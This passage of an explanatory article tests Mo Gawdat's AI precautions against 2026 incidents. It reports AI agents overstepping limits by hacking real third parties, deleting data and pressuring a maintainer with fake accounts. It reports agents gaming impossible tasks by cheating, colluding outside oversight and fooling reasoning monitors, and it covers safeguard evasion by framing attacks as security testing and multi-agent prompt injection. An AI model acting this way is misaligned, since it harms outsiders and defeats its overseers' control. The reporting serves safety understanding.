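A developer also can't easily keep the useful coding and leave out the kind that worried Good and Tegmark. The model that OpenAI paused had also entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better training schedule. Six later record-setting entries credited its work, the first needing 3,030 steps and the last 2,890. Another AI, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, produced one of the six after reading the first model's entry. The gains were small, and the later entrants presumably added ideas of their own,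 but an AI had improved the training of AI and a second AI had built on the result.

### Distraction from present harms

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, complained in November 2026 that existential risk was "stealing all the attention". He told Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he had a thousand other worries about things already on their way. These included the damage to schools and the effect on jobs, which he said called for policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. Gomez made a similar complaint in 2023. He wanted people to discuss large numbers of fake social media accounts and chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight.

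Gawdat largely agrees. He told Taha that he avoids discussing existential risks because "they diffuse the focus on the immediate important threats". His emphasis has since moved further in that direction. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that there was "absolutely nothing wrong with AI" and a lot wrong with human values, above all with capitalism's drive to cut labour costs. According to the programme notes for The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), he thinks the people in charge of AI are more dangerous than the technology and predicts that 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027.

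Mollick's complaint therefore applies more to Gawdat's list than to Gawdat himself. None of the three rules would do much for schools, and only the rule about code would have protected jobs, mostly those of programmers. The rules on live internet access and on AIs instructing each other seemed more remote from daily life in 2023, when the danger they addressed was still hypothetical. By 2026 the harm was real, as several agents had ignored their instructions on other people's websites.

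## What happened as agents spread?

Gawdat could still say in 2023 that nothing had gone bad. But by the summer of 2026, AI models in tests run by Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government institute had attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

### The internet rule

By then, live internet access was an ordinary product feature. ChatGPT got plugins within four months of launch, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that fills in forms and places orders in a web browser. But the most serious known cases involved models that their developers thought were offline.

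Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scanned about 141,000 transcripts of past cybersecurity tests and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents in which Claude had entered outside systems without permission. It later found a fourth, from January, in a batch it had missed. That September, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

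Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up of the tests, which an outside partner had built, gave it access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The four incidents spanned seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

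| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it |
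| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third parties' accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it found out otherwise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the targets were real, it generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the incidents on biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

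This resembles Gawdat's story of the money-making program, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. But unlike that program's owner, the testers had told the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that released models have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

Anthropic also believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That strongly supports the part of the internet rule about live access, but not the part about public release, because the incidents happened during the kind of pre-release testing that Gawdat's comparison with medicine would require.

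The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately connected its models to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it uses permissive conditions to find out what an attacker could do with a model. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

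In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) says it caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the attack by replaying it with different information. During a long task, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added statements that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the outside world's replies.

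With about four added pieces of information about the victim, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, if asked, that real people would be harmed.

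The replays were simulations, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the newest Anthropic model they tried, Opus 5.5, did better. Even so, the gap between what models say they would do and what they do is a problem for Gawdat's June condition that developers should know what they are releasing. Questioning Mythos 5 would have given a misleadingly good impression of it, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how badly it could behave.

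Milder cases came from everyday work as well as tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but these cases make it harder to treat the problem as limited to hacking exercises.

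### The code rule

Developers abandoned the code rule more completely than the others. AI now writes code for them and has taken over part of the work of studying AI. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and Claude reviewed them.

Gawdat and Tegmark feared that coding would lead to recursive self-improvement. AI does now help to improve AI, as the training contest showed, but none of the 2026 incidents involved a model building a more capable successor. A model that can write software can also find flaws in it, and the harm came from this more ordinary use of coding skill, which often benefits criminals or spies.

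*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed attacks on about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude. The attackers got around the model's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, which is far below the rate Gawdat gave Bartlett but still too fast for a person to check each one.

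In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

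These cases are better described as human misuse than as machines acting alone, because people chose the victims and wanted the results. Gawdat was right to count this misuse among his urgent dangers, but the code rule would have helped only if every capable developer had followed it, including those that give their models away, because attackers could have switched to the model of any developer that didn't.

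### The agent rule

AI developers now treat delegation between AIs as a selling point. OpenAI trains and sells systems in which one agent gives work to others. OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026, lets people run an agent on their own computer and connect it to their accounts. Some owners let their agents post to each other on a forum called Moltbook. Anthropic describes a case in which an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The attack required internet access but not a second AI.

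The clearest test of the agent rule came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The count of 700 attackers comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at the safety research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and read unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

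OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hard hacking test called ExploitGym, intending each one to work alone and offline. Some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way in five days, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. They then wrongly inferred that the automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject those answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer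 never checked transcripts for cheating, so the intrusion could not have raised their scores.

One agent did much of the organising. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments for the group even though doing so ruined their own chances of passing the test.

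The agents did limited damage. They gained full control of one Hugging Face server, took some private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released to selected customers, copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

Gawdat had worried that nobody would be reading what the machines told each other, and nobody was reading these agents' messages. Agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. The delay also bears on Gawdat's question about how anyone would trace the damage to its source. An internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July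 didn't know what that activity meant. OpenAI says its monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but the company had not run it on these tests.

The messages also changed what agents did. One paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions did not cover harm to an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no authority to give it.

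A year earlier, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) had found a similar weakness in the experiments reported in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They planted hostile instructions in material that one agent in a team would read. When the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks through web pages led the team to run the attacker's code in 58 to 90% of trials, depending on the software coordinating the agents. Some attacks worked even when the individual agents refused harmful requests, because a bad instruction can look like a legitimate report once another agent has passed it on.

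Bad reasoning can mislead a supervising AI in much the same way. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its earlier incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Monitors that blocked dangerous actions as they happened did better, so a supervising AI is still useful, but it needs more to go on than what the other model says.

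Some agents read the board and left, calling the activity unethical. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset, another told it not to contact a real person without explicit consent. This gives a little support to the older hope that AIs might restrain each other. However, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

The case fits Gawdat's fear better than it fits his accusation. OpenAI had not told these agents to instruct each other, and had tried to keep them apart. But it believes the habit spread from other training that taught models to work in teams. If so, a ban that applied only during dangerous tests would have come too late. To prevent this, a developer would have had to follow the agent rule throughout training and give up the agent teams it wanted to sell.

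Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents. But in AISI's tests, one Mythos 5 agent deliberately exposed its own account login so that others could use it, then left them written instructions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Which precautions came back

The rule against connecting AI to the internet has partly returned inside the laboratories. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI no longer connects models to the internet by default in its cyber tests. OpenAI is building more isolated environments and now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

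Developers are now disconnecting the models they study from the internet while their customers' agents keep browsing. This reverses the order Gawdat had in mind, in which models would stay in the lab first and go online later. One reason is that customers get models with more safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

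Isolation is also less dependable than it sounds, as Bostrom warned. OpenAI's agents were designed to be offline, but they reached the internet through the package service, which needed a connection to fetch software. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs could no longer guarantee agents would stay inside their test environments.

No developer has brought back the rule against teaching AI to code. OpenAI has responded to the rule against letting agents prompt AI by training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, while still letting them delegate. This aim is narrower than Gawdat's and more compatible with selling agents.

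Public releases have meanwhile come under loose government review. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government can therefore delay a model, as a drug regulator can delay a drug, but it has no comparable standard of proof for deciding whether a model is safe.

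### Gawdat's own use of agents

In 2026 Gawdat forecast an explosion in the number of agents and described AIs filling management roles at his own start-up. Managers largely tell others what to do, and if any of those others are AIs, the arrangement breaks the agent rule as he gave it to Taha. The version he gave Bartlett is less strict and would allow such a company once people knew what they were putting out in the world.
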